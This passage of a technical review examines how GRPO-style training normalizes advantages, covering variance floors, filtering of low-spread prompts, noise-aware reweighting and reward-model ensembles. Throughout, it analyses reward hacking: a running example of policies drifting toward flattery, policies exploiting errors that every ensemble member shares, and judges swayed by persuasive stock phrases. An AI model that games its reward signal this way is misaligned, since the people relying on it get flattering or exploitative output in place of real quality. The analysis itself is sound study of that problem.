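| Group standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4% | 87.1 ± 1.2% | 58.3 ± 0.9% | 85.9 ± 0.6% |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5% | 85.3 ± 1.3% | 55.7 ± 1.1% | 85.4 ± 0.6% |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6% | 84.2 ± 1.5% | 54.1 ± 1.3% | 86.1 ± 0.6% |

These comparisons are better controlled than the DARLING ablation. On the smaller model, the team tried five learning rates with each divisor and three random seeds for each combination. The published results use the rate that worked best without the division, so the choice of rate doesn't explain why the runs with the division did better.

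The advantage disappeared on the larger model. The team points out that this model could already solve 68% of its training problems, so few problems produced groups with both right and wrong answers, and those that did were similarly hard. In a single run on harder problems, the 7-billion-parameter model again did better with the division, scoring about 6 points higher on a separate competition test than without it. An earlier abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* described the improvement in stability and convergence as consistent, but the current version limits it to training in which the questions differ enough in difficulty.

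Ge and colleagues leave reward models to future work, but part of their argument also applies to them. Multiplying all the scores for one prompt by a constant multiplies the objective's slope and curvature, and the scores' standard deviation, by the same constant. If the policy is equally likely to write each response in groups A and B, the objective for group A is 100 times flatter than for group B, so steps 100 times larger are safe. The division therefore makes sense for continuous scores too, as a way to raise the reward-model score quickly on every prompt.

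A step that raises the reward from a reliable checker also raises the number of correct answers, but a higher score from a reward model doesn't necessarily mean better answers. When a group's scores are nearly tied, the slope may consist mostly of scoring error, and a larger step then moves the policy further in the direction of that error. In the additive model of scores, the observed spread contains both true quality and error, so the division enlarges the step for a flat objective whether or not its direction is reliable.

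With 0/1 rewards, a small standard deviation means that successes or failures are rare, and a rare success on a hard problem is worth learning from. But with continuous scores, it can mean that all the responses are about equally good, so even a perfect update would improve them very little. The theory also assumes exact gradients, which removes the main drawback of taking large steps on noisy data.

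Li, Zhang and colleagues argue from the opposite side but reach a compatible conclusion. They expect the division to help when rewards are reliable and to do harm when rewards are both noisy and tightly clustered. The curvature argument thus applies to a reward model to the extent that the model stays reliable as scores get closer. The four reward models in *Discretizing Reward Models* evidently do not stay reliable, since they separated right answers from wrong ones but gave different scores to equally good answers.

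Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that could ease the conflict. It keeps the division but selects each prompt with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of its recent rewards. On average, this selection cancels the effect of the division on the prompts' weights, while each update keeps its normalized size. A prompt like A would come up one-hundredth as often as a prompt like B. On the 7-billion-parameter model, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, about one point above the version without the division. The team tested it only with 0/1 rewards, where much of the benefit came from skipping problems that the model already solved.

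### What developers use

Developers differ in how they treat learned rewards. *DeepSeekMath* divided reward-model scores by the group standard deviation in 2024. DARLING dropped the division in 2025, and Ono and colleagues used centred advantages in their 2026 experiments on summarization and instructions. Li, Jiang and colleagues cite REINFORCE++, a 2025 training algorithm, and *Magistral*, Mistral AI's 2025 report, as examples of batch scaling. But *Magistral* concerns a reasoning model, and developers usually train those on answers a program can check, so it is weak evidence about practice with reward models.

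Common open-source libraries can train with or without the division. Changing the divisor therefore takes little engineering work, and developers can test it on their own reward model and prompts. Hugging Face's TRL has an option for reward scaling. The verl library also supports both settings, and Li, Zhang and colleagues ran their comparisons in it, as did Ge and colleagues.

Readers can't reliably infer what a training run did from the algorithm's name. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, another GRPO variant, all subtract an equivalent baseline and differ, for 0/1 rewards, in how they treat the group standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO divides by it but discards groups in which it is zero. Many teams also change one of these parts and keep the name GRPO, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did for their baseline run without the division. Comparing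 published results on learned rewards therefore requires checking each run's divisor, learning rate and KL coefficient.

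## Floors on the denominator and removal of low-spread prompts

Developers can also keep the division and limit its effect on near-tied groups. They can add a constant to the group standard deviation or set a minimum value s for the divisor. They can also exclude groups with a small spread from the update, or multiply each group's advantages by a weight calculated from a model of the scoring error.

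The table shows what each method does to the top response in groups A and B. Here c is the centred score, σ is the group standard deviation, and w is a weight between 0 and 1.

| Method | Advantage | Top response, A | Top response, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain division | c / σ | 1.604 | 1.604 |
| Added constant of 0.0001 | c / (σ + 0.0001) | 1.595 | 1.603 |
| Floor of 0.5 | c / max(σ, 0.5) | 0.060 | 1.604 |
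| Dropping groups below 0.5 | c / σ if σ ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1.604 |
| Weight from an error model | w × c / σ | 0.606 | 1.604 |

The weight in the last row is the correlation between score and true quality, which equals the square root of the reliability. For group A, it is 0.38 if the error spread t is 0.02.

### Added constants

Training libraries add a constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores in a group are identical. In their 2025 releases, TRL added 0.0001 and verl added 0.000001. The larger constant shrinks group A's advantages by about 0.5% and the smaller one by about 0.005%. The effect is small even for the tightest groups. For eight bfloat16 scores between 2 and 4, the smallest nonzero spread is about 0.005, and adding 0.0001 to it shrinks the advantages by only 2%.

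Some authors, including Mroueh, instead put the constant under the square root and divide by √(σ² + ε), which gives the constant more effect. With ε = 0.0001, group A's advantages shrink by 12%.

A much larger constant would limit the amplification, but it would also shrink the advantages in groups with a wide spread. Adding 0.5 to the standard deviation cuts the top advantage in group A to 0.06 and the top advantage in group B from 1.60 to 1.27.

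Statisticians used a constant for this purpose long before GRPO. Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu (2001), in *Significance Analysis of Microarrays Applied to the Ionizing Radiation Response*, looked for genes whose activity changed after radiation. They divided each gene's average change by its variability, estimated from a few samples. A gene with tiny estimated variability could rank highly despite a negligible change, so they added the same positive constant to every gene's denominator.

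### What a variance floor changes

A floor of 0.5 gives group A advantages of −0.04, −0.02, 0 and 0.06 and leaves group B's unchanged. A floor of s changes each prompt's weight from 1/σ to 1/max(σ, s), so no weight can exceed 1/s. With s = 0.5, group A's weight falls from 53.5 to 2, while group B's stays at 0.535.

As the floor s approaches zero, the advantages become ordinary z-scores. Once s exceeds the spread of every group, all centred scores are divided by s, which is equivalent to centring alone with a different learning rate and KL coefficient. In the earlier batch of 90 near-tied groups like A and 10 groups like B, the near-tied groups account for 90% of the total absolute advantage with plain division, 25% with a floor of 0.5 and 8% with centring alone.

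In the flattery example, a floor makes the strength of a scoring error's push depend on the error's size again. With a floor of s = 0.5, a score gap of 0.03 has the same effect as a gap of 0.06 under centred advantages. Without a KL penalty, the policy takes about 1,800 units of time to go from 50% to 99% flattery, compared with 20 under plain division. With *DeepSeekMath*'s penalty weight, it settles at 82% flattery, compared with 68% for centred advantages. But a score gap of 3 keeps the group's spread above the floor until about 97% of answers are flattering, so the floor gives almost no protection against large errors.

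*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2023) describes a similar floor in DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system for video games and simulated robots. DreamerV3 divides returns, which are sums of future rewards, by max(1, S), where S is a running estimate of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns in a batch. This shrinks large returns to a standard size but leaves small ones unchanged, which avoids amplifying noise when rewards are rare. Because DreamerV3 computes S over a whole batch, it is a precedent for the floor but not for applying one to each prompt's group.

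### Choosing the floor

The right floor depends on t, the spread of the error that remains within a group after subtracting the mean. A group that contains only error has a spread of about t, so a floor of s reduces its typical advantage from 1 to t/s. Reducing that advantage to 0.1 requires a floor ten times t. If t is 0.02, the floor is 0.2, well below group B's spread. If t is 0.3, the floor is 3, which is above group B's spread and would make the normalization close to plain centring.

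One way to estimate t is to score the same groups several times, subtract the group mean on each pass, and measure how much each response's centred score varies between passes. If the reward model's weights are fixed, this captures only numerical variation, and only when the batch shape or number format changes. Scoring reworded versions of each response is more informative, as Zheng and colleagues' travel-plan experiment showed.

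Disagreement between reward models also captures some of the fixed error, but it misses any error the models share. The earlier estimate of 0.5 to 0.7, from the ten models in *Secrets of RLHF*, is probably too high for setting a floor on near-tied groups.

A third option, which needs no estimate of error, is to set s at a quantile of the standard deviations of recent groups, such as the 20th percentile. This adapts to any reward scale, but it assumes that a fixed share of groups is unreliable. In the batch with 90 groups like A, the 20th percentile is group A's spread, so the floor would have no effect. The 95th percentile is group B's spread, and a floor there would amount to centring for the whole batch.

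A floor set by a running quantile can also fall as the policy improves and the spreads of its groups narrow, which allows the division to amplify ever smaller differences. Developers can prevent this by combining the quantile with a fixed minimum, as DreamerV3 does with the 1 in max(1, S).

### Reward scales and small real differences

A fixed floor is measured in score units, so a value that suits one reward model can be useless for another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, give an example of two groups scored with CLIPScore, which rates how well an image matches a text. The first group has scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and the second has 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Plain division gives both groups advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A floor of 0.005 would leave the first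 group's advantages unchanged and reduce the second's to −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. But with the floor of 0.5 from the running example, the largest advantage would be 0.03 in the first group and 0.003 in the second, and the policy would learn very little from either.

The same mismatch can arise between prompts. Suppose a reward model's scores span 5 points for essays but only 0.5 points for equally large quality differences in code. A floor of 0.5 would not affect the essay groups but would weaken most updates for code. Using a separate floor for each kind of prompt would help, but the developer would then have to estimate t for each kind.

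A floor that suits the start of a run may not suit the rest of it. If developers retrain the reward model partway through, its scale may change, and they then need to reset the floor. Even if the reward model stays the same, more groups fall below a fixed floor as their spreads narrow. The reward updates for these groups shrink while the KL penalty stays at full strength, so learning slows down. This slowdown is desirable if the remaining score differences are mostly error, but wasteful if they are real.

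If group A's reliability were 0.9, the order of its responses would be informative, but the floor of 0.5 would still make its update 27 times smaller. The update's direction would be unchanged, so the policy could eventually learn a small but consistent preference, though it would need roughly 27 times as many updates. Dropping the group would remove that chance. In *GDPO*, models trained without the division never learned to use the correct format, and a high floor could similarly prevent a policy from learning from a weak but useful signal.

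### The floor and the shrinkage rule

The shrinkage rule multiplies centred scores by the estimated reliability. A floor approximates this rule for narrow groups but differs from it for wide ones. The table gives the advantage of a response one standard deviation above the mean in a large group, with an error spread of 0.3 and a floor or threshold of 0.6.

| Standard deviation of scores | Floor | Dropped below threshold | Weighted by √reliability | Shrunk |
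|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.96 |

At a spread of 0.3, the differences between scores may be entirely error, yet the floor still produces advantages half the usual size. At a spread of 2.0, the advantage stays at 1 with the floor, whereas with shrinkage a large, reliable difference has a proportionally large effect.

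The main benefit of a floor is that it is less sensitive to a poor estimate of t than shrinkage is. For group A, doubling t from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the top response's shrunk advantage to about a sixth, whereas doubling the floor only halves the advantage. A threshold for dropping groups is the most sensitive of these choices, because a small change in the threshold or in one score can switch a group's entire update on or off.

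Weighting by √reliability instead minimizes the squared error in recovering the z-score of true quality. Under that target, even a tiny real difference should produce a full-sized update, so group A's top response keeps an advantage of 0.61, ten times what the floor gives it. A developer who thinks small improvements should count for less needs the floor or the shrinkage rule.

### Dropping low-spread prompts in RAGEN-2

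The most extensive tests of filtering by spread come from Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*. They trained language models on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid. They were concerned that models came to produce varied, fluent reasoning that had little to do with the particular problem.

The appendix includes a lower bound on the error of a gradient computed with z-scored advantages. For G responses to one prompt,

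expected squared error ≥ (1/G) × (noise variance / reward variance) × mean squared gradient length

where the gradient is that of a response's log-probability. The proof treats each reward as an expected value plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation divides the noise variance by the reward variance, and averaging over G independent responses divides the result by G. Wang and colleagues describe the error as growing in proportion to 1/reward variance.

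That growth has a limit, because the reward variance includes the noise. In the additive score model, the ratio is t²/(V + t²), or 1 minus the reliability, so it cannot exceed 1.

The theorem assumes that the noise averages zero for any given prompt and response, so it covers only noise that changes each time the same response is scored. If a reward model always overrates flattery, the extra score is part of the expected score and is treated as signal in the proof. If a reward model always gives the same text the same score, the noise variance is zero and the bound is vacuous.

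Filtering works as follows in the experiments:

1. The policy makes several attempts at each task, and the software computes the variance of their rewards.
2. It ranks the prompts from highest to lowest variance.
3. It keeps prompts from the top of the list until they account for a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90%, and updates the policy on those alone.

In the batch with 90 groups like A and 10 like B, this rule would keep only the 10 groups like B. It doesn't use a fixed threshold, so it needs no adjustment when every reward changes by the same factor.

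The next table shows the best success rate during training for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, without and with the filter.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% → 21.3% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 95.7% → 97.3% |
| GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
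| Dr. GRPO | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |

MetaMathQA and Countdown are mathematical tasks. The filter usually helped, but amplification by the group division can't be the main reason, because PPO gained most and has no such division. Wang and colleagues instead point to the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, a term that encourages varied output. Both have about the same strength for every prompt, so they dominate the update where the reward signal is weak and pull the policy towards generic reasoning.

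If this explanation is right, dropping a group has an advantage over applying a floor. A floor weakens the group's reward signal but leaves its KL penalty and entropy bonus in place, so those terms dominate even more. Dropping the group removes all three.

In a more direct test on Sokoban, the team trained four policies, each on one quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance. The policies trained on the two highest-variance quarters succeeded 21.1% and 19.5% of the time, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two. Completing a puzzle earns 10 points, so the low-variance groups could not have mixed successes with failures. Their attempts differed only in smaller rewards and penalties, such as 0.1 points per action, much like the all-failure groups in the Dark Room experiments.

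Other results are less consistent. Keeping only the half of the groups with the smallest variance reached 29%, which is worse than the 44% from keeping the half with the largest variance but better than the 17% from using all the groups. Across tables that appear to describe the same set-up, the unfiltered result also ranged from 12.9% to 17% and the filtered result from 23.6% to 38%, so differences of a few points in these experiments mean little.

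Filtering lowered success when all prompts had similar variance. In one FrozenLake run with GRPO, the ratio of the standard deviation of the prompts' variances to their mean was one third, and filtering lowered success by 5 points. In two Sokoban runs where this ratio was above 1, filtering raised success by 3.2 and 4.6 points. A rule that always removes the lowest-ranked prompts discards useful data when those prompts are no worse than the highest-ranked ones. Developers can calculate the ratio from a single batch before deciding whether to filter.

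The filter also stopped helping on FrozenLake once 80% or more of the agent's moves were random. Luck then produced much of the reward variance, so high variance no longer identified useful prompts. Reward-model errors could have the same effect. Skywork V1 scored correct answers to the Wimbledon prompt 18 points apart, which would place that prompt near the top of a ranking by reward variance.

All these rewards came from the tasks themselves. The results support filtering when low variance means that every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded, but none of the experiments tested filtering on scores from a learned preference model.

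### Noise-derived weights for right-or-wrong rewards

A checker's errors are easier to model than a reward model's because a reward of 0 or 1 can be wrong only by being flipped. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each reward is flipped with the same probability p. The paper is mainly about correct answers that follow from faulty reasoning.

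Their method, S-GRPO, first estimates the true success rate q from the observed rate r̄:

q = (r̄ − p) / (1 − 2p), limited to values from 0 to 1

It then looks for the weight w that brings the observed z-scored advantage closest, in squared error, to the one that correct rewards would have produced. Both have an average of zero and a variance of 1, so the best weight is their correlation:

w = (1 − 2p) × √( q(1 − q) / (r̄(1 − r̄)) )

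The table gives this weight for groups of eight. Groups with 5, 6 or 7 correct responses have the same weights as those with 3, 2 or 1.

| Correct responses | w if p = 0.10 | w if p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

With p = 0.15, a single success among eight responses is no more than the assumed error rate would produce by chance, so the method ignores the group. S-GRPO thus derives both its gradual weights and its cut-off from one assumption about errors. But the cut-off also discards rare successes on hard problems, which are valuable when they are real.

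Shen and colleagues trained three models on 8,500 mathematics problems and measured average accuracy on four benchmarks. S-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO by 3.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 1.5 points at 3 billion and 4.5 points at 7 billion. It also beat Dr. GRPO by 2.2 to 2.5 points, but the team ran Dr. GRPO themselves only for the smallest model, where the gain was 2.4 points. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, ordinary GRPO learned almost nothing in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving.

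On the 7-billion-parameter model, setting p = 0.10 raised accuracy from 49% to 54% within 50 steps, but accuracy then dipped temporarily. With p = 0.15, accuracy rose more slowly but more steadily.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) allows different error rates for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. It proves that these errors weaken the average learning signal and lower the success rate at which training settles, although the policy still improves on the reference model. According to its formula, if both error rates are 10%, the signal keeps 80% of its strength on a prompt the policy solves half the time, but only 50% on one it solves 5% of the time.

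With equal error rates, that remaining fraction is S-GRPO's weight w. S-GRPO multiplies the weakened signal by w again, leaving a quarter of its original strength on the harder prompt. El Mansouri and colleagues instead estimate the error rates and try to restore the signal, so that the average gradient matches the one from correct rewards. Restoring the signal removes bias but makes each update noisier, while S-GRPO accepts bias to reduce noise. The correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in programming when the team applied it to existing reward models.

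Both error models treat flips as random once the true answer is known. El Mansouri and colleagues mention judges that accept wrong solutions because of persuasive stock phrases, but that error depends on the wording, and a policy can learn to exploit it. Neither method would detect such a pattern. The methods' formulas also don't apply directly to groups A and B, where an error shifts a score by some amount instead of flipping it.

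### A power law for image rewards

Sun and colleagues worked with continuous scores, including those of HPS-v2.1, a model of human preferences between images. They note that such models give very similar scores to images generated from the same prompt, which makes the 1/σ weight large. Their method, Super-Linear Advantage Shaping (SLAS), replaces the group division with a power law:

advantage = sign(c) × |c|^(1 + γ)

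where γ is positive. It then divides by the standard deviation of the batch. With γ = 1, the centred scores in group A become −0.0004, −0.0001, 0 and 0.0009, and those in group B become −4, −1, 0 and 9. The top response in group B now has 10,000 times the advantage of the one in group A, compared with 100 times under centring.

SLAS suppresses small differences more than a floor does, and it also changes the relative sizes of advantages within a group. The team considers large advantages safer to learn from, but they aren't when the reward model makes a large error. In a group of two, the 18-point gap between the two correct Wimbledon answers gives centred scores of 9 and −9, which become 81 and −81 with γ = 1, before the batch division.

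The team compared SLAS with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators that divides by the group standard deviation. Both methods trained on a combination of CLIP and HPS-v2.1 scores. The table gives results on two benchmarks that test whether images follow their prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 0.9 billion parameters and FLUX.1 Dev has 12 billion.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | DanceGRPO | SLAS |
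|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |

The clearest difference is on FLUX.1 Dev, where DanceGRPO lowered the GenEval score by 0.12 and SLAS avoided the loss. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking. On long prompts, however, SLAS also left the model slightly worse than before training.

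SLAS removes the group division, adds the power law and introduces batch scaling, but the team did not test these changes separately, so batch scaling alone might account for much of the improvement. The team also recommends filtering out prompts with low reward variance, but leaves that to future work.

None of these experiments tests a variance floor on scores from a learned preference model. SLAS comes closest because it reduces the influence of near-tied groups in training with HPS-v2.1. Training with and without the division still needs to be compared under matched conditions, and that experiment could also test several floors.

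## Reward-model ensembles and uncertainty weights

Developers can train an ensemble, a set of reward models that score the same responses, and use the disagreement between the models to set a variance floor. They can also average the scores, which reduces the errors that differ between the models.

### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose M reward models give one response the scores r_1 to r_M. Developers usually combine them in one of three ways:

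- the mean, r̄
- the minimum, min(r_1, …, r_M)
- the mean minus a penalty, r̄ − λs², where s² is the variance of the M scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty

The minimum and the penalized mean are pessimistic because they lower a response's score when the models' scores for it differ. A response that exploits an error in one model then gains little unless the other models also overrate it.

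Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can make low scores more likely but pays a cost for moving away from the ensemble's distribution of scores. If b is the weight of that cost, the worst the adversary can do is

effective score = −b log( average of exp(−r_i/b) )

This approaches the mean as b grows and the minimum as b approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2b, which is the penalty rule with λ = 1/(2b). For simplicity, the team sets b to the KL penalty weight, so λ needs no tuning.

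Suppose eight of ten models score a response 5 and the other two score it 1. The mean is 4.2 and the minimum is 1.

| b | Exact formula | Mean minus s²/(2b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| 1 | 2.54 | 2.78 |
| 0.04 | 1.06 | −31.4 |

With *DeepSeekMath*'s KL weight of 0.04, the penalty rule gives a score far below any that the ten models assigned. Hahami and colleagues point out this failure but still recommend the penalty rule as the default for small ensembles, because the finer shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of √(2/(M − 1)) with M models, which is 71% for five models and 100% for three.

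The paper's mathematics doesn't establish whether disagreement between reward models should lower the score. A Bayesian version of the derivation reverses the signs, so disagreement raises the effective score. The paper contains no experiments, so the choice between the rules depends on training results.

### Ensemble results on overoptimization

Coste, Anwar and colleagues introduced the three rules to RLHF in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Using the gold-model set-up of Gao and colleagues, they found that pessimistic combinations reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), but found that policies still exploited features that every ensemble member overrated, since disagreement between members cannot reveal errors they share. They also reported that the minimum can do worse than the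 mean when the ensemble is small or its members make similar mistakes.

More recent results are mixed. Ono and colleagues trained policies against three reward models with the variance penalty and measured how often a gold model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers. Compared with training on one reward model with centred advantages, the ensemble lowered this win rate by 7 to 26 percentage points in four summarization tests and raised it by 11 and 5 points in two tests on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions.

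The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size comparable, which put the ensemble at a disadvantage. But in the one test with full-sized members, the win rate was still about 6%, compared with 21% for the single model. Three members also give the noisiest variance estimates anyone is likely to use. These results are stronger evidence against a small ensemble with a variance penalty than against averaging.

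Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, built a larger ensemble with little extra compute or storage. They trained one reward model with 2 billion parameters, froze everything except its last layer, and trained ten versions of that layer, called heads, on the same preference data. Training the initial model took 51 hours on four GPUs, and training the heads took another 7. The ensemble takes up 9.34 GB, while ten separate models would need about 90 GB.

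The ten heads disagreed widely. On four sets of test prompts, the variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. The gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied from head to head, so GRPO's mean subtraction would not remove all of the disagreement.

The heads' disagreement need not be largest where the reward model is most wrong. All ten heads use the same frozen features, so they share any error in those features. Fitting a linear head to a given set of comparisons also has essentially one best solution, so the heads probably differ mostly because of their random starting weights and short training.

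### Averaging before the z-score

Suppose each model's error has variance t² within a group, and a fraction k of that variance comes from errors that all the models share. The error variance of their average is

t² × (k + (1 − k)/M)

The next table uses the same group as before, with a true spread of 0.1 and an error spread of 0.3. A single reward model has a reliability of 0.10 on this group.

| Reward models | Reliability, independent errors | Reliability, half the error variance shared | Reliability, no true differences | Typical z-scored advantage |
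|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0 | 1 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging four reward models with independent errors triples the share of the update that reflects quality. In a group of eight, a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the mean gets an advantage with the right sign 76% of the time, up from 64% with one model. If the four models share half their error variance, this falls to 67%, and adding more models cannot raise reliability above 0.18.

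The last column doesn't change because dividing by the standard deviation restores the spread that averaging removed. When there are no true differences between responses, averaging four independent models halves the spread of the scores from 0.3 to 0.15. Centred advantages would also halve, but z-scored advantages return to full size. Averaging therefore improves the direction of an update without reducing its size, which doesn't help in groups without true differences because no direction is correct there.

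Dividing by the group's standard deviation can even make a shared error more influential when models are averaged. Suppose four models all overrate flattering answers by 0.3, half of a large group's answers are flattering, and all the answers are equally good. Each model also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one model, flattering answers have an average z-scored advantage of 0.45. Averaging the four models halves the standard deviation of the independent error but leaves the shared error unchanged, so the average advantage rises to 0.71. If the advantages were only centred on the group mean, without the division, the average would be 0.15 in both cases.

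If a trainer instead z-scored each model's scores separately before averaging them, the models' disagreements would partly cancel and the advantages would shrink. In a large group with no true differences, four models with independent errors would produce advantages of typical size 0.5 instead of 1. With many such models, the size would approach the square root of one model's reliability, which is the weight that best recovers the z-score of true quality. Shared errors would still count as agreement. None of the experiments described in this section used this order.

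### Penalties in a near-tied group

A variance penalty responds directly to disagreement among the reward models, but it may not solve the problem of size because it changes the scores before the division. In a near-tied group, the penalty can become the main difference between responses.

Suppose the scores in groups A and B are ensemble means. The models' scores have a variance of 0.01 for the first three responses in each group and 0.06 for the fourth, and λ is 1.

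| Response | Penalty | Penalized score, A | Z-scored, A | Penalized score, B | Z-scored, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.99 | −0.90 | −0.01 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 1.51 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.99 | −0.90 | 4.94 | 1.60 |

Group B's advantages hardly change. In group A, the fourth response's advantage goes from 1.60 to −0.90 because its penalty is only 0.05 larger than the others. The policy now learns mainly to write responses that the reward models score similarly. Similar scores might be a reasonable tie-breaker with a small weight, but the division gives them a full-sized update. Without the division, the fourth response's advantage would be only −0.0075.

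The penalty also contains error. Suppose three models each have an independent error of 0.1 on every response. A penalty based on the true variance would be the same for every response and cancel. But the estimated variance is 0.01, give or take 0.01. With the theoretical λ of 12.5 for a KL weight of 0.04, the penalty therefore varies by 0.125 between responses by chance. This gives the penalized score a total error of 0.138, which is worse than the 0.1 from a single reward model.

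Taking the minimum causes a similar problem. The lowest of four independent scores is on average about one error spread below the mean. If the error spread is 0.1 for one response and 0.3 for another, the minimum lowers the second response's score by about 0.2 more than the first's, which is over ten times the spread of group A. When all responses have the same error spread, this shift cancels, but the minimum is still a noisier estimate than the mean. In the example with a true spread of 0.1 and four independent models, reliability is 0.18 with the minimum and 0.31 with the mean.

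### Weights from prediction intervals

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes a method called UARM that applies uncertainty to the advantages instead of the scores. It needs only one reward model, which predicts a range for each response's rating as well as a single score. Training proceeds in two stages:

1. The reward model learns to predict a series of quantiles, such as the rating that a response has a 10% chance of falling below. The median serves as the score.
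2. A held-out fifth of the training data shows how wide the range between quantiles must be to contain 90% of actual ratings. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment conformal prediction.

During policy training, the width of each response's interval gives a noise variance n_i². As in the shrinkage rule, the method subtracts the noise variance, here averaged over the group, from the observed score variance:

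signal variance = max(0, σ² − average n²) + ζ

Here ζ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a response with centred score c_i, the advantage is

signal variance / (signal variance + n_i²) × c_i / √(signal variance)

The divisor is the square root of the signal variance, so for a given observed spread it shrinks as the noise rises. On its own, this would amplify noisy groups even more than GRPO does, so the weight in front has to offset it. The next table shows this for a response with a centred score of 1 in a group whose observed standard deviation is 1.

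| Noise variance, equal for all responses | Divisor | Score after division | Weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 3.16 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

When all responses are equally noisy, the result is the z-scored advantage multiplied by √reliability. The paper describes this case as ordinary GRPO because the weight is the same throughout the group. But the weight still differs between groups, which limits how much near-tied groups influence the policy. If each score in group A had a noise spread of 0.02, the noise variance would exceed the observed variance, and the group's advantages would fall almost to zero.

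The compensation can fail when noise differs within a group, because the divisor depends on the group's average noise while each response's weight depends on its own. In group B, if all four scores have a noise variance of 0.1, the top response gets an advantage of 1.58. If the noise variance of the other three rises to 4.5, the divisor falls from 1.84 to 0.32 and the top response's advantage triples to 4.74, even though its own score is no more reliable. Ordinary z-scores in a group of four can't exceed 1.73.

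The formula also appears to overestimate the noise. It divides the full width of the 90% interval by 1.645, but under a normal distribution that width is about 3.29 standard deviations. This makes the estimated noise variance four times too large, so the method would estimate the signal as zero in any group whose true reliability is below 0.75.

The paper illustrates the method with four responses to a request for brief advice. A wordy answer scores 20, a good short one scores 8, and the group mean is 9. GRPO gives the two answers advantages of 1.66 and −0.15. A wide interval around the wordy answer's score would reduce its advantage to nearly zero. But the weight is always positive and the mean stays at 9, so the good answer would still get a negative advantage.

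The experiments tested only whether the intervals can be used to identify accurate predictions. On three datasets, each method selected the half of the test responses for which its uncertainty was lowest. The table gives the share of the variation in that half's ratings that the scores explained.

| Dataset | Half chosen at random | Ensemble | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
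| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Predictions selected using the intervals were better than those selected using ensemble disagreement, and the intervals require only one pass through one network. However, the experiments include no reinforcement learning. The abstract lists less reward hacking among the results, but the limitations section leaves such tests to future work.

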